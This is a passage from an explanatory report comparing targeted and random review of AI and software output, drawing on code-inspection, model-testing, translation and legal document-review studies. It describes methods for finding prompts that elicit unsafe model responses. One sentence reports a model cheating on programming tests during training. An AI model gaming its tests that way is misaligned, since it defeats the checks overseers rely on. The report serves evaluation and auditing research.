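Adding reviewers may not help much either. In *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) randomly varied the number of reviewers and sessions in 88 inspections of a real product at Lucent. Teams of four did not find significantly more defects than teams of two, though the study did not vary the reading method. For a fixed review budget, this result is a reason to have the extra people read other outputs.

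### Adding missed errors to the yield formula

These results make it possible to correct the earlier formula. Let r be the share of errors that reviewers recognise in the outputs they read during an ordinary check, and r′ the same share during a targeted check. The targeted audit finds more errors when:

(p′ / p) × (r′ / r) > (t′ / t) × (H / (H − S))

In the running example, suppose reviewers recognise 60% of the errors in an ordinary check. A random spot-check then finds 24 errors instead of 40. If knowing the trigger helps reviewers recognise 75% of the errors in marked answers, the targeted audit finds 72 instead of 96, which is 3 times as many as the spot-check rather than 2.4 times.

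Focus could also have the opposite effect if reviewers look only for the suspected mistake and overlook others in the same answer. In this example, the random spot-check would do better only if r′ fell below 25%. With a weaker trigger, a smaller drop would be enough.

The experiments don't provide a value of r that an organisation can adopt. Bosch's pairs found most of the known defects and Lucent's teams found a minority, although both groups were professionals. An organisation can estimate its own r by copying Bosch's method, in which a knowledgeable colleague inserts typical errors into some outputs and reviewers check those outputs without knowing which ones were altered.

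### Reading code compared with testing it

Some of the best-known figures on faults found per hour come from Basili and Selby's 1987 experiment, which compared reading code with testing it. Neither method is a random spot-check, so the results can't show whether random or targeted review finds more faults per hour.

Later experiments of the same type show how unstable such figures are. Runeson, Stefik and Andrews (2014), in *Variation Factors in the Design and Analysis of Replicated Controlled Experiments*, analysed three experiments in which students looked for faults in programs of about 200 to 250 lines. Each program had nine faults, and each student inspected one program and tested another.

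| Experiment | Students | Defects per hour, inspection | Defects per hour, testing | Average time, inspection | Average time, testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 | 1.46 | 1.74 | 105 min | 115 min |
| Repeat by the same researchers | 14 | 1.94 | 1.20 | 93 min | 152 min |
| Version by other researchers | 22 | 1.31 | 0.41 | 115 min | 117 min |

Inspection found significantly more defects per hour than testing in two of the three experiments, but the difference was not significant in the original. The repeat used the same programs and instructions at the same university. Its testers chose to work much longer but found no more defects than the inspectors, so their hourly rate fell. The third experiment used different programs and different versions of both methods, and inspection's hourly rate was much higher than testing's.

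One team's measured yield is a poor predictor of another team's yield. Runeson and colleagues cite a survey of repeated software engineering experiments in which 82% of repeats by the original researchers confirmed the first result. When other researchers repeated the experiments, only 26% of the repeats fully confirmed it and another 28% partly confirmed it.

Comparisons of hourly yield also depend on which hours the researchers include. An inspector usually sees the faulty line straight away, but after a failed test a developer must still find the cause. *Efficiency Analysis of Defect-Detection Techniques* (Wagner, 2004) therefore divides the number of faults by all the person-hours spent on set-up, testing or reading, locating faults and repairing them. For AI output, the equivalent total would include the time to trace a wrong answer to its source and correct it.

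### Choosing tests and measuring what they find

Studies of test selection are more relevant to the choice between random and targeted review because they compare ways of deciding what to check. The experiment by Asgari and colleagues described earlier is one example, though they counted items rather than hours.

*Random Testing versus Partition Testing* (2011), a master's thesis, compared the two approaches on Buddi, a conventional open-source program, using JUnit to run tests and Randoop to generate random ones. Partition testing covered significantly more of the code at the 10% level, but the difference in the rate of faults was not significant. One program is too little evidence to show that the methods are equally good, but the result fits the simulations in which dividing inputs into groups brought only a modest gain.

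The study also shows that coverage is a poor substitute for yield, because a test can run a faulty line of code without revealing the fault.

Field data also support Frankl and colleagues' objection to judging tests by the number of failures they find. Wagner cites research on one software system in which a third of the faults would each cause a failure less than once in 5,000 years on average, and only 2% would do so more often than once in 50 years. On a three-year military software project, he compared faults found per person-hour with two measures of how much the failure rate fell per person-hour. He found no correlation among the three, so the tests that found the most faults per hour were not reliably the ones that did most to prevent failures.

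### Ranking work by errors per hour

*Defect prediction* is software engineering's nearest equivalent to a targeted audit. A program ranks files or code changes by warning signs, such as their size or a history of bugs, and developers review them from the top of the list. A ranking can look accurate simply because it puts the largest files first. Large files are more likely to contain a defect, but they also take longer to read.

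*Effort-aware* evaluation corrects for this. A common measure is the share of all defects that developers would find with the first 20% of the effort needed to review everything. Researchers often estimate effort from lines of code, which is better than counting files but doesn't measure the hours spent on review.

In the running example, the benefit of checking marked answers first depends on whether effort is measured in answers or hours. Suppose that reviewers start with the marked answers and recognise every error. After checking 20% of the answers, or 2,000, they have found about 62% of the errors. Checking everything would take 1,075 hours, at 9 minutes for each marked answer and 6 for each of the others. In 20% of that time, or 215 hours, reviewers can complete 10 hours of set-up and check about 1,367 marked answers, finding 55% of the errors. Checking in random order would find about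 20% by either measure, ignoring set-up.

The same correction applies to long answers from a language model. Suppose each claim has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. An answer with 5 claims then contains an error 4.9% of the time, and one with 20 claims 18.2% of the time. If checking time is proportional to the number of claims, the longer answer takes four times as long to check but is only 3.7 times as likely to contain an error, so reviewers who choose long answers find slightly fewer wrong answers per hour. Using length as a trigger for review improves that rate only if each claim in a long answer is also more likely to be wrong, or takes less time to check.

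### From code to text written by a model

Of these studies, the Lucent experiment most resembles reviewing prose, because nobody can run a requirements specification to check it. Its readers had to notice omissions, ambiguities and contradictions, as reviewers of a legal memo do. But most of the text was in a formal tabular notation, which makes some inconsistencies easier to find by following a procedure.

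The Bosch inspectors could compare the code with a specification that the researchers treated as free of defects. Reviewers of model output often lack such a reference. They can check a summary against its source document, but to check a legal answer they may first have to find the right statute, especially after a retrieval gap. This search adds to t′, so the time per defect at Bosch is a poor guide to the time per error in legal research.

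In the experiments that Runeson and colleagues analysed, students reported roughly as many false defects as real ones. Such false alarms may take longer to resolve in prose than in code. A programmer can often settle a doubt about code by running it with a suitable input, but a doubtful sentence in a memo may need a second reader or more research. The yield calculation should include that time even when the sentence turns out to be right.

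The inspection method is more likely to carry over to model-written text than the experiments' numbers. Scenario and perspective readers had to produce something, such as a description of a function or a set of test cases, before they judged the document. A reviewer of a legal answer could likewise write down what a cited case decided before reading the model's account of it. Testing whether this finds more errors per hour would require a separate experiment that records review times.

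Every document in these experiments also contained several defects. In the running example, 96% of the answers are correct, so a reviewer doing a random spot-check may read dozens in a row without finding an error. That might make reviewers less attentive or more inclined to trust the next answer. If so, r would be lower in a random spot-check than among marked answers, where about one in six is wrong, and the targeted audit would have a further advantage that none of these studies measured.

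## What comparisons on language models found

The inspection experiments kept the document fixed and varied how people read it. Researchers who test language models have come closer to the decision an auditor faces, because they vary which items they check. They give targeted and random methods the same number of items, but nearly all count questions or responses rather than hours. Most also choose which questions to ask a model, rather than which of its existing answers to check.

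### Bug hunts against the clock

The earliest studies limited people's time. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced CheckList in *Beyond Accuracy* as a method for testing language software one ability at a time, such as handling negation or recognising synonyms. They gave 18 people with experience in the field two hours to test how well BERT, an early language model, could decide whether two questions mean the same thing. Six worked unaided, six received a short list of abilities to test, and six received the list plus a tool that produces many test sentences from a template.

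In about two hours, including time spent reading instructions, unaided testers found an average of 2.2 bugs that they rated as worth investigating. Testers with the list found 5.5, and those who also had templates found 6.2, so most of the gain came from the list. The checklists in the Lucent experiment didn't help, but they only contained questions about a document that readers already had. The CheckList list led people to try inputs they would not have thought of. Unaided testers covered about three abilities each, while the other testers covered between seven and eight.

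Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, used a language model to write tests. Their tool, AdaTest, has GPT-3 propose dozens of test sentences, runs them through the software being tested and shows the user the most likely failures. The user keeps the valid ones, which GPT-3 imitates in the next round. Ten experts working in eight-minute sessions found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList. Another 24 people with no technical background found about ten times as many with AdaTest as with a tool that had them write every test themselves.

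In both studies, all the participants were trying to provoke errors, and the researchers compared ways of helping them. Neither study had a random baseline, so we can't tell from the results how many errors the same people would have found by checking a random sample of real output for the same amount of time.

### Choosing questions that a model will probably get wrong

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *ProEval*, a study from Google DeepMind, did include a random baseline. The model under test was Gemini 2.5 Flash. The questions came from StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require unstated steps of reasoning, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each method could ask 100 questions per run, and the researchers averaged ten runs. The random method drew its questions from the same pool as ProEval, which works as follows:

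1. A program converts each question into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that questions with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. A statistical model known as a Gaussian process predicts a failure score μ for every question, along with the uncertainty σ of that prediction. Past results from other language models inform its starting assumptions.
3. The program keeps the questions for which μ + βσ ≥ λ, where λ is the score that counts as a failure and β sets how much weight uncertainty gets.
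4. From these it asks the question with the most uncertain prediction, because that answer should be the most informative.
5. It updates its predictions and repeats the process until it has used up the budget.

| 100 questions from a fixed pool | Random | ProEval | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate, StrategyQA | 17.3% | 48.0% | 2.8 |
| Failure rate, GSM8K | 7.0% | 30.0% | 4.3 |

These figures are for the better of two versions, though the other was only two points behind on each test. ProEval also found its first failure sooner, after three or four questions instead of nine to twelve. However, the failures it found were more alike than those in the random sample, so some of the 48 may be repeats of one weakness. This matters if the aim is to discover new failure mechanisms. Counting mechanisms would require grouping the failures, which *ProbeLLM* (2026) does automatically.

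In a second experiment, Gemini 3 Pro wrote new questions for Gemini 2.5 Flash to answer. ProEval prompted Gemini 3 Pro with existing questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash would probably fail and an instruction to write a harder question with the same features.

| How Gemini 3 Pro wrote the questions | Failures, StrategyQA style | Failures, GSM8K style |
|---|---|---|
| Without examples | 30.3% | 7.3% |
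| With randomly chosen examples | 22.3% | 6.3% |
| With examples chosen by ProEval | 40.3% | 27.7% |
| With examples chosen by ProEval and an assigned topic | 26.0% | 31.3% |

The second and third rows are the cleanest comparison because the instructions were the same and only the choice of examples differed. The assigned topics in the last row were meant to make the questions more varied, but on StrategyQA-style questions this version did worse than no guidance.

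That setback may be specific to Gemini 3 Pro as the question writer. When GPT-5 wrote the StrategyQA-style questions instead, 15.1% of the unguided questions caused failures, compared with 39.8% to 43.2% of the guided ones. Guidance also helped when the model being tested was GPT-5, a stronger target. Unguided questions of the two kinds caused failures 5.1% and 3.2% of the time, while guided questions did so 15% to 21% of the time.

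An organisation with a single system would struggle to copy the method, because it relies on records of many other models' performance on the same or similar questions. It also relies on answers being easy to mark. Both sets of questions have short answers that a program can compare with an answer key, so marking 100 questions takes about the same effort whichever method chose them. With 100 legal memos, the effort could depend on which memos were chosen.

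### Which prompts deserve repeated testing

A language model can respond differently to the same prompt because it picks each word partly by chance. If a prompt causes a failure on 2% of attempts, five attempts will miss the failure about 90% of the time, and 150 attempts will miss it about 5% of the time. Few organisations can run 150 attempts on every prompt, so they need some way to choose which prompts to test that many times.

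Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, tried to predict which prompts would repay the effort. They used 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety test based on categories of risk in laws and company policies, and two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B. A failure in this study is an unsafe response, not a factual mistake. The procedure had five steps:

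1. They sent each prompt to the model five times, and a different model, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether each response was unsafe.
2. They trained a program to predict unsafe responses from the meaning and wording of the prompt. It scored each prompt without having seen the results for that prompt or for others with the same intent.
3. They set aside the prompts that had already failed. The remaining ones all had the same record of five attempts and no failures.
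4. They ranked the remaining prompts by score and selected the top tenth.
5. They checked the ranking against 150 new responses to every prompt. A prompt had a hidden failure if at least one of those responses was unsafe.

The random baseline was a tenth of the same failure-free prompts, drawn by chance.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with no failure in five attempts | 4,923 | 5,610 |
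| Share of these with a hidden failure | 16.0% | 3.8% |
| Share with a hidden failure in the top-ranked tenth | 40.8% | 7.1% |
| Lift (95% interval) | 2.54 (2.30–2.81) | 1.87 (1.34–2.36) |
| Recall, ranked tenth | 25.4% | 18.7% |
| Recall, random tenth | 10% | 10% |

For Qwen, the top tenth contained 493 prompts, of which 201 had hidden failures. A random draw would need about 1,250 prompts to find as many. The ranking needed about 39% as many responses as random selection, or 47% counting the first five attempts on every prompt, which both methods require. But about three-quarters of Qwen's hidden failures were outside the top tenth.

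Much simpler rankings usually did almost as well. Broadwater and Broadwater also ranked prompts by their similarity to the five closest prompts that had already failed, which gave a lift of 2.40 for Qwen and 1.68 for Gemma. Putting the longest prompts first gave a lift of 1.64 for Gemma but only 0.82 for Qwen, which is worse than a random draw. A trigger that helps with one model can therefore waste effort with another.

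The extra attempts hardly changed the overall rate of unsafe responses, which for Qwen was 7.50% with five attempts per prompt and 7.54% with 150. Five attempts were enough to measure how often the model failed, but they missed about half of the prompts that could make it fail.

A smaller experiment with 313 prompts from another safety test, StrongREJECT, had results in the same direction, but it is weak evidence because it involved so few failures. In each of its four comparisons, the top-ranked tenth contained between one and three hidden failures. The largest lift, almost 5, came from a comparison with only two hidden failures, one of which was in the top-ranked tenth.

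### A matched comparison that found no gain

Hongmin Li's *Targeted Tests for LLM Reasoning* is the clearest counterexample. Li wrote a bank of 12 short reasoning tasks, later 18, including arithmetic problems with a tempting wrong shortcut and puzzles about the order of things. A program could present each task in up to 27 ways by combining three choices:

- ask for a direct answer, a brief explanation or a check for shortcuts;
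- add nothing, an irrelevant number or a misleading hint;
- give normal, reversed or interleaved reading instructions.

A uniform sampler picked each option with equal probability. An adaptive sampler gave each option a score s and picked it with probability proportional to 1 + s/τ. The scores of the options in a prompt moved 5% of the way towards 1 after an apparent error and 5% of the way towards 0 after a correct answer. During a run, τ fell from 1 to 0.2, so the scores had more influence near the end. Both samplers used the same tasks, models, number of responses and rules for confirming errors.

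| Run | Responses, both samplers | Confirmed errors, adaptive | Confirmed errors, uniform | Distinct failing prompts found by both / adaptive only / uniform only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three models, 12 tasks | 270 | 15 | 17 | 9 / 1 / 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 18 tasks | 90 | 2 | 3 | 2 / 0 / 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 18 tasks, all scores starting at zero | 192 | 13 | 11 | 11 / 1 / 0 |

Before confirmation, the adaptive sampler had found 14 apparent errors in the last run and the uniform sampler had found 12. These errors came from 13 distinct prompts, and both samplers had found 12 of those prompts. Over all three runs, the adaptive sampler found 30 confirmed errors in 276 responses and the uniform sampler found 31.

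The design gave the adaptive sampler little room to do better. It could learn which presentations led to apparent errors but not which tasks did, because it drew the tasks at random. It also had little time to learn. In the last run, it received only 24 responses before starting again from zero, and a single apparent error raised an option's chance of being drawn from 33% to between 34% and 38%.

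The overlap in the last run is also suspiciously high. Each sampler tried about five of the 27 possible presentations of each task, so independent draws would seldom have hit the same failing prompts. The two samplers used the same sequence of tasks and the same seeds (the starting values for a program's random choices), so they may have drawn largely the same prompts. If so, the run barely tested the difference between them.

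The counts are also small. If the confirmed errors are independent, totals of 30 and 31 are compatible with a true advantage of up to about 60% for either sampler, but they are evidence against a gain as large as ProEval's in this setting.

More importantly, both samplers drew from a bank that Li had built to provoke errors, and about 11% of the uniform sampler's responses were confirmed errors. The study therefore tests adaptive selection within a targeted set. It doesn't compare targeting with random sampling of ordinary use. In the running example, this would be like using a second rule to choose among the 1,500 marked answers. If the second rule proved useless, reviewers would still find errors in 16% of the answers they read.

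### Apparent and confirmed errors

In Li's experiments, a program extracted the final answer from each response and compared it with an answer key. A mismatch could mean that the model was wrong, but it could also mean that the added wording had changed the task, the program had extracted the wrong words, or the model had given the right answer in an unexpected form. Li counted a mismatch as an error only after a reviewer had ruled out these other explanations.

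This review confirmed 61 of the 65 mismatches in the three runs as errors. The four false alarms mattered most in the smallest run, where the samplers had tied at three apparent errors each and the review reduced one sampler's count to two. Tasks with one short answer are about the easiest to mark automatically, so other kinds of output should produce more false alarms.

In the safety study, one author scored 200 responses without seeing GPT-4o-mini's labels and agreed with 80% of them. About a fifth of the responses that GPT-4o-mini had labelled failures were acceptable to the author. False alarms are especially troublesome in that study because one unsafe label in 150 is enough for a prompt to count as a hidden failure. If GPT-4o-mini wrongly flagged one safe response in 1,000, a prompt that produced only safe responses would have a 14% chance of being counted as one. The ranking program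 learned from the same labels, so some of its lift may come from predicting GPT-4o-mini's mistakes.

Automatic marking can also hide errors. When Gemini 3 Pro wrote questions for ProEval, it also supplied the answers. Four of the researchers solved 80 of these questions and found that eight of the supplied answers were wrong. On five of those eight, Gemini 2.5 Flash had given the same wrong answer, so the program had recorded a success. Huang and colleagues conclude that their failure rates are underestimates. However, the check pooled questions from guided and unguided methods, so it can't show whether the harder, guided questions had more faulty answers.

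False alarms can distort a comparison even when both samples go through the same automatic check. Suppose the checker in the running example catches every wrong answer but also flags 5% of the correct answers in a random sample. A trigger selects unusually long answers, which cause more false alarms, so the checker flags 15% of the correct ones. If the trigger is worthless, the true error rate is 4% in both samples. But the checker flags about 8.8% of the random sample and 18.4% of the targeted one, for an apparent lift of 2.1. Reviewers can correct for this by confirming the apparent errors from both samples under the same rules, without knowing which sample each one came from.

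### Reviewing conversations that have already taken place

The comparison that most resembles an audit used blinded human reviewers from the start. Chen, Hafeez and Paracha (2026), in *Signals*, took existing records of AI agents handling retail and airline customer service in a benchmark called τ-bench, where another language model plays the customer. They selected 100 conversations in each of three ways:

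- at random;
- from conversations with at least ten customer messages;
- by a score based on warning signs and other signals.

A program computed the signals without calling a language model. The signals included customers rephrasing a request or asking for a human, agents repeating themselves, and failed or looping actions. They also included expressions of thanks, because the researchers wanted to find good examples as well as bad ones.

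Three experts labelled all 300 conversations in one shuffled queue. They judged whether each conversation gave a developer enough evidence to suggest an improvement, and the majority decided. The benchmark separately recorded whether the agent had completed the task. The last row of the table combines the two results.

| Out of 100 conversations | Random | Ten or more customer messages | Signals |
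|---|---|---|---|
| Informative to a developer | 54 | 74 | 82 |
| Agent failed the task | 37 | 70 | 52 |
| Informative and failed | 28 | 59 | 50 |

The signals did best by the researchers' measure. Finding each informative conversation took an average of 1.22 labels with signals and 1.85 with random selection, making the signals about 1.5 times as efficient. Their advantage over the simple length rule was not statistically significant.

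The length rule in the table would suit an auditor looking for errors, because it found the most failed tasks, with a lift of 1.9 compared with 1.4 for the signals. The signals were better at finding successful conversations worth learning from, such as those where the agent breached policy but still completed the task. The choice of method depends on whether the organisation wants to correct failures or improve the agent.

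The gain also depended on the setting. In retail, 78% of the conversations selected by signals were informative, compared with 35% of those selected at random. In airline conversations, every method scored between 86% and 96%, which left little room for improvement. The experts often disagreed about borderline cases, and the share of conversations each called informative ranged from 57% to 74%. Chen, Hafeez and Paracha also warn that their signals will miss a conversation that runs smoothly but contains a false statement. That may be the most important kind of error for a legal research assistant.

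### The missing measurement of reviewers' time

No published study appears to have timed people reviewing a language model's existing output under both random and targeted selection. The *Signals* experiment counted labels rather than time, although long conversations take longer to read. Ignoring set-up time, the length rule would find fewer failed tasks per hour than a random draw if its conversations took more than 1.9 times as long to judge. A record of how long the experts spent on each conversation would have shown whether they did.

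The closest timed evidence is about hints within an item, not about which items to check. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) hired 21 professional translators to mark errors in English-to-German translations. Some worked unaided, and others started from errors that a GPT-4-based system had highlighted. The time per marked error was 71 seconds without the highlights and 31 seconds with them.

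The AI supplied most of the extra marks that make the yield look more than doubled. It highlighted 1.51 errors per passage by itself, and translators who started from its highlights ended with 1.63, while unaided translators marked only 0.45. The study doesn't establish how many of the additional marks were real errors. The time per passage, which doesn't depend on the number of marks, fell by only about 10%, from 58 seconds to 52.

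In the same experiment, at least, pointing translators to suspected errors didn't make them overlook others. Zouhar and colleagues inserted nonsense into some translations and made sure that the AI didn't highlight it. Translators with AI highlights marked 71% of these planted errors, compared with 56% for those without.

They also considered skipping the passages in which the AI had found no errors, about 24% of the total. Translators had marked no errors in 88% of those passages, so skipping them all would save nearly a quarter of the work but miss the errors in the other 12%. The purpose was to rank translation systems, and the missed errors would hardly change the ranking. An organisation that has to correct individual errors might not accept missing them.

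Other recent comparisons leave out human reviewers. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that targeted checks during training stopped a model from cheating on programming tests. Random checks failed to stop it, even with about twice as many. The researchers measured the model's later behaviour, not the number of errors reviewers found.

In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked AI-written drafts with planted errors against companies' financial statements, one line at a time. When it could look up only one line, it caught the error in 32% of 25 drafts, while a random choice would be expected to catch 15%. With three lines it caught 48%, but three different lines chosen at random would catch about 45%, so choosing well made little difference by then.

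## What legal document review and citation checking found

Lawyers faced the choice between random and targeted checking long before they used language models. In a lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and a company may have a million emails and files to search. Researchers have compared random and targeted methods on real collections, though they measured effort in documents reviewed rather than hours. The reviewers were looking for relevant documents, not errors, so recall here means the share of those documents they find.

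### How document review works

The party that wants documents sends a written request. One request was for everything a company had about fantasy football and gambling on football. The company must make a reasonable search and hand over whatever fits the request, except legally privileged material, such as confidential advice from its lawyers. Traditionally, the company runs a keyword search and has people read the results.

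In *technology-assisted review*, people label some documents as relevant or not, and a program learns from the labels to rank the rest. Lawyers have disagreed about which documents people should label. Cormack and Grossman (2014), in *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery*, compared three answers:

- In random training, reviewers label documents drawn by chance until the program seems good enough. They then read the documents that it ranks highest.
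- In continuous active learning, reviewers start with 1,000 documents from a keyword search. The program learns from those labels and picks the 1,000 unread documents most likely to be relevant. Reviewers label these, the program learns again, and the cycle continues until they have found enough.
- In simple active learning, reviewers also start from a keyword search, but the program then picks the documents it can't classify confidently. When training ends, reviewers read the highest-ranked documents.

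The study compares ways of training a program to rank documents for review. It doesn't test random spot-checks, because reviewers read from a ranked list even when the program was trained on randomly chosen documents.

### Eight reviews with a simulated reviewer

Cormack and Grossman tried the methods on eight review tasks. Four came from TREC, a long-running series of tests of search technology, and four from real legal matters. Between 0.25% and 3.92% of the documents in each collection were relevant. A computer simulated the reviewer's decisions by looking up the label each document had received in an earlier review. Those labels contained mistakes, as a real reviewer's would. Cormack and Grossman scored the results against a more careful set of judgments.

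The measure was the number of documents the reviewer had to read, including those used for training, to reach 75% recall. For random and keyword-only training, the table uses the training size that turned out best, which a real team couldn't know in advance.

| Review task | Documents in collection | Relevant | Read with continuous active learning | Read with random training | Read with keyword-only training |
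|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid commodity deals | 723,537 | 2,454 | 6,000 | 56,000 | 43,000 |
| Deals under an accounting rule | 723,537 | 9,514 | 11,000 | 26,000 | 20,000 |
| Financial forecasts | 723,537 | 1,826 | 6,000 | 99,000 | 16,000 |
| Football | 723,537 | 8,850 | 11,000 | 35,000 | 16,000 |
| Regulator's request A | 1,118,116 | 4,001 | 11,000 | 85,000 | 66,000 |
| Regulator's request B | 409,277 | 6,236 | 8,000 | 20,000 | 39,000 |
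| Subpoena C | 293,549 | 1,170 | 4,000 | 7,000 | 9,000 |
| Regulator's request D | 405,796 | 15,926 | 18,000 | 37,000 | 34,000 |

Random training needed more documents in every task, from just under twice as many to more than 16 times as many. Without hindsight, it could need far more. In the forecasts task, it needed 521,000 documents with a training set of 2,000 and 154,000 with a training set of 8,000.

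Reading documents in random order, the closest equivalent to a random spot-check, would mean reading about three-quarters of each collection, or between 220,000 and 839,000 documents. In the forecasts task, continuous active learning found about 230 relevant documents for every 1,000 read. Random training produced a poorly trained ranking that found 14 per 1,000, which was still several times the 2.5 that reading in random order would find.

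Simple active learning came within 2,000 documents of continuous active learning in every task, but only with the ideal training size. In the task about prepaid commodity deals, it needed 7,000 documents if training stopped after 5,000, and 237,000 if training stopped after 2,000. Continuous active learning avoids this risk because training can continue until the review ends.

The gap between random training and continuous active learning was usually widest where relevant documents were rarest. In the running example, 4% of the answers are wrong, which is close to the share of relevant documents in request D. Random training needed only about twice as many documents as continuous active learning for that request. Cormack and Grossman had no collections with more than 10% relevant documents, and they expected the advantage to be smaller in such collections.

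### Random starts and keyword starts

The researchers also ran continuous active learning from a random starting set instead of keyword results. In seven tasks this made little difference, adding at most 4,000 documents to read. In the forecasts task, the number to read rose from 6,000 to 637,000, which is 88% of the collection and no better than reading in random order.

The random starting set of 1,000 documents contained only two relevant ones, too few for the program to learn from. This was close to the average of 2.5 implied by the base rate of 0.25%. The keyword search, which someone had written quickly without knowing the collection, looked for words such as "earnings" and "profit". About 13 times the base rate, or 3.4%, of its results were relevant, so 1,000 of them would contain about 34 relevant documents.

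Keyword-only training drew all its training documents from the search results, and the program chose none of them. It beat random training in six of the eight tasks. The two exceptions suggest how a trigger can fail. In request B, the search used 98 terms and matched so many documents that only 1.9% of its results were relevant, compared with 1.5% of the whole collection. In subpoena C, the search had a higher lift but found only 26% of the relevant documents.

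Training on a mixture of documents, with the first 1,000 taken from keyword results and the rest drawn at random, did better than purely random training in all eight tasks. But it still needed more documents than continuous active learning every time.

### Whether targeted training misses whole kinds of document

Supporters of random training worry more about overlooking some kinds of relevant documents than about effort. Cormack and Grossman quote Schieneman and Gricks (2013), who feared that hand-picked examples would be "less than representative of the entire population of relevant documents". For example, a program that learns only from emails containing the word "profit" might never find relevant emails that use a nickname for the deal.

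Cormack and Grossman accept that this could happen if training stops before the review begins. They find it harder to imagine with continuous active learning, where the program keeps learning as reviewers exhaust the easy documents and reach harder ones. They also argue that random samples are themselves biased towards common kinds of document.

In their example, a collection has a million emails and 100,000 spreadsheets, and 1% of each kind is relevant. A random training set of 1,100 documents would contain about 1,000 emails, ten of them relevant, and about 100 spreadsheets. There is about a 37% chance that none of those spreadsheets is relevant. The program might then treat all spreadsheets as irrelevant and rank them near the bottom.

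The example shows that random training can have blind spots, but it doesn't show that keyword training has none. If the relevant spreadsheets contain only numbers, a keyword search may miss them too. The experiment can't show whether this happened because it measured recall over all relevant documents, not for each kind. In most tasks, continuous active learning slowed noticeably at about 70% recall, and the relevant documents it hadn't found by then could have been mostly of one kind. Reviewers can check for such a gap by drawing a random sample from the documents they have set aside.

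The scoring may also have favored targeted methods. In the four legal matters, any document the original review team never looked at counted as irrelevant. If the original search missed some kinds of relevant documents, a new method that missed the same kinds would not score lower for it. In the four TREC tasks, the simulated reviewer's labels came from earlier work by Cormack and a colleague that used continuous active learning. The more careful judgments used for scoring those tasks came from TREC's own random samples, so the possible bias is less of a concern there.

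The simulation also left out the time reviewers spend reading. Cormack and Grossman suspected that real reviewers would work better with continuous active learning, because similar documents would arrive together and relevant ones would appear early, but they left this for others to test. By their figures, random training would outperform continuous active learning in request D only if its documents took less than about half as long to read.

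### Later tests and the move from relevance to errors

Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest (2017), in *Automatic and Semi-Automatic Document Selection for Technology-Assisted Review*, examined a later TREC competition in which teams could let a program select documents by itself or help it by hand. Each method's score was the share of its top R documents that were relevant, where R was the total number of relevant documents to find. A fully automatic method scored 0.71, while two methods with human help scored 0.67 and 0.51. They found no evidence that chance, rule-breaking or inconsistent judgments explained the order.

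This result supports letting a program choose what people read next, but it isn't an independent replication of the 2014 study. The newer study didn't test random training, and two of its three authors had run the 2014 one. In the 2014 study, the methods ranked in the same order with two other learning algorithms.

A generative language model can judge every document directly from the written request, so a review may need no training set. People must instead decide which of the model's judgments to check. The 2014 experiment offers little guidance on that choice because relevant documents resemble each other, as emails about football share names and vocabulary, while two wrong judgments may have nothing in common except the mechanism that produced them.

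In Broadwater and Broadwater's safety experiment, ranking prompts by their similarity to earlier failures gave lifts of about 2, far below the 13 that a quick keyword search achieved for financial forecasts. An auditor can still copy the procedure by feeding each confirmed error back into the ranking, but will probably save less work.

### Error rates of AI legal research tools

The first large studies of AI legal research tested systems that are now out of date. In 2024, Dahl and colleagues asked general-purpose models about US federal court cases. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) gives the error rates as 58% for GPT-4 and 88% for Llama 2. The models did worse on lower-court cases than on Supreme Court cases, and worse on obscure cases than on prominent ones, so an auditor could have used either feature to decide which answers to check.

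Magesh and colleagues (2025) tested commercial tools that retrieve legal documents before answering. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) summarises the study, which used more than 200 questions and finished testing in April 2024. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each gave false or misleading information on more than one question in six, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research did so on about one in three.

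These rates depend on what counts as an answer. Ask Practical Law AI refused or gave an incomplete response to more than 60% of the questions. Its error rate over all questions was similar to that of Lexis+ AI, which answered 65% of them accurately. But because Ask Practical Law AI gave so few complete answers, at least two in five of them were false or misleading. An auditor who reviews only complete answers would see this higher rate.

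One false-premise question asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool named a real case with a real citation, but another judge had decided it. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said its own tests had found a lower error rate, and LexisNexis had already released a newer version. LLRX warns that the results may not apply to the products lawyers use now.

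The table breaks down results by type of question for the research systems that Das and colleagues tested in 2026. It gives the share of answers with at least one unsupported or wrong claim, for questions that a legal expert wrote by hand. Each figure is based on only 26 to 32 questions.

| System | GDPR, general research | GDPR, false premise | Civil code, general research | Civil code, false premise |
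|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search with GPT-5 | 15.6% | 30.8% | 30.8% | 32.3% |
| Meaning-based search with GPT-5 | 15.6% | 23.1% | 15.4% | 38.7% |
| Keyword search with GPT-4 | 21.9% | 23.1% | 11.5% | 9.7% |
| Meaning-based search with GPT-4 | 0% | 11.5% | 7.7% | 6.5% |
| Keyword search with Llama 3 8B | 34.4% | 53.9% | 30.8% | 41.9% |
| Meaning-based search with Llama 3 8B | 28.1% | 30.8% | 19.2% | 54.8% |

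False-premise questions had higher error rates in ten of the twelve comparisons, but often not by much. In the running example, a trigger needs a lift above 1.67 to be worthwhile. If false premises are rare in ordinary use, the lift is roughly the error rate on false-premise questions divided by the error rate on general questions. By that estimate, the trigger would exceed the threshold in only four of the twelve comparisons. Applying it would also take a lot of expert time, because someone has to know the law to notice that a question assumes something false.

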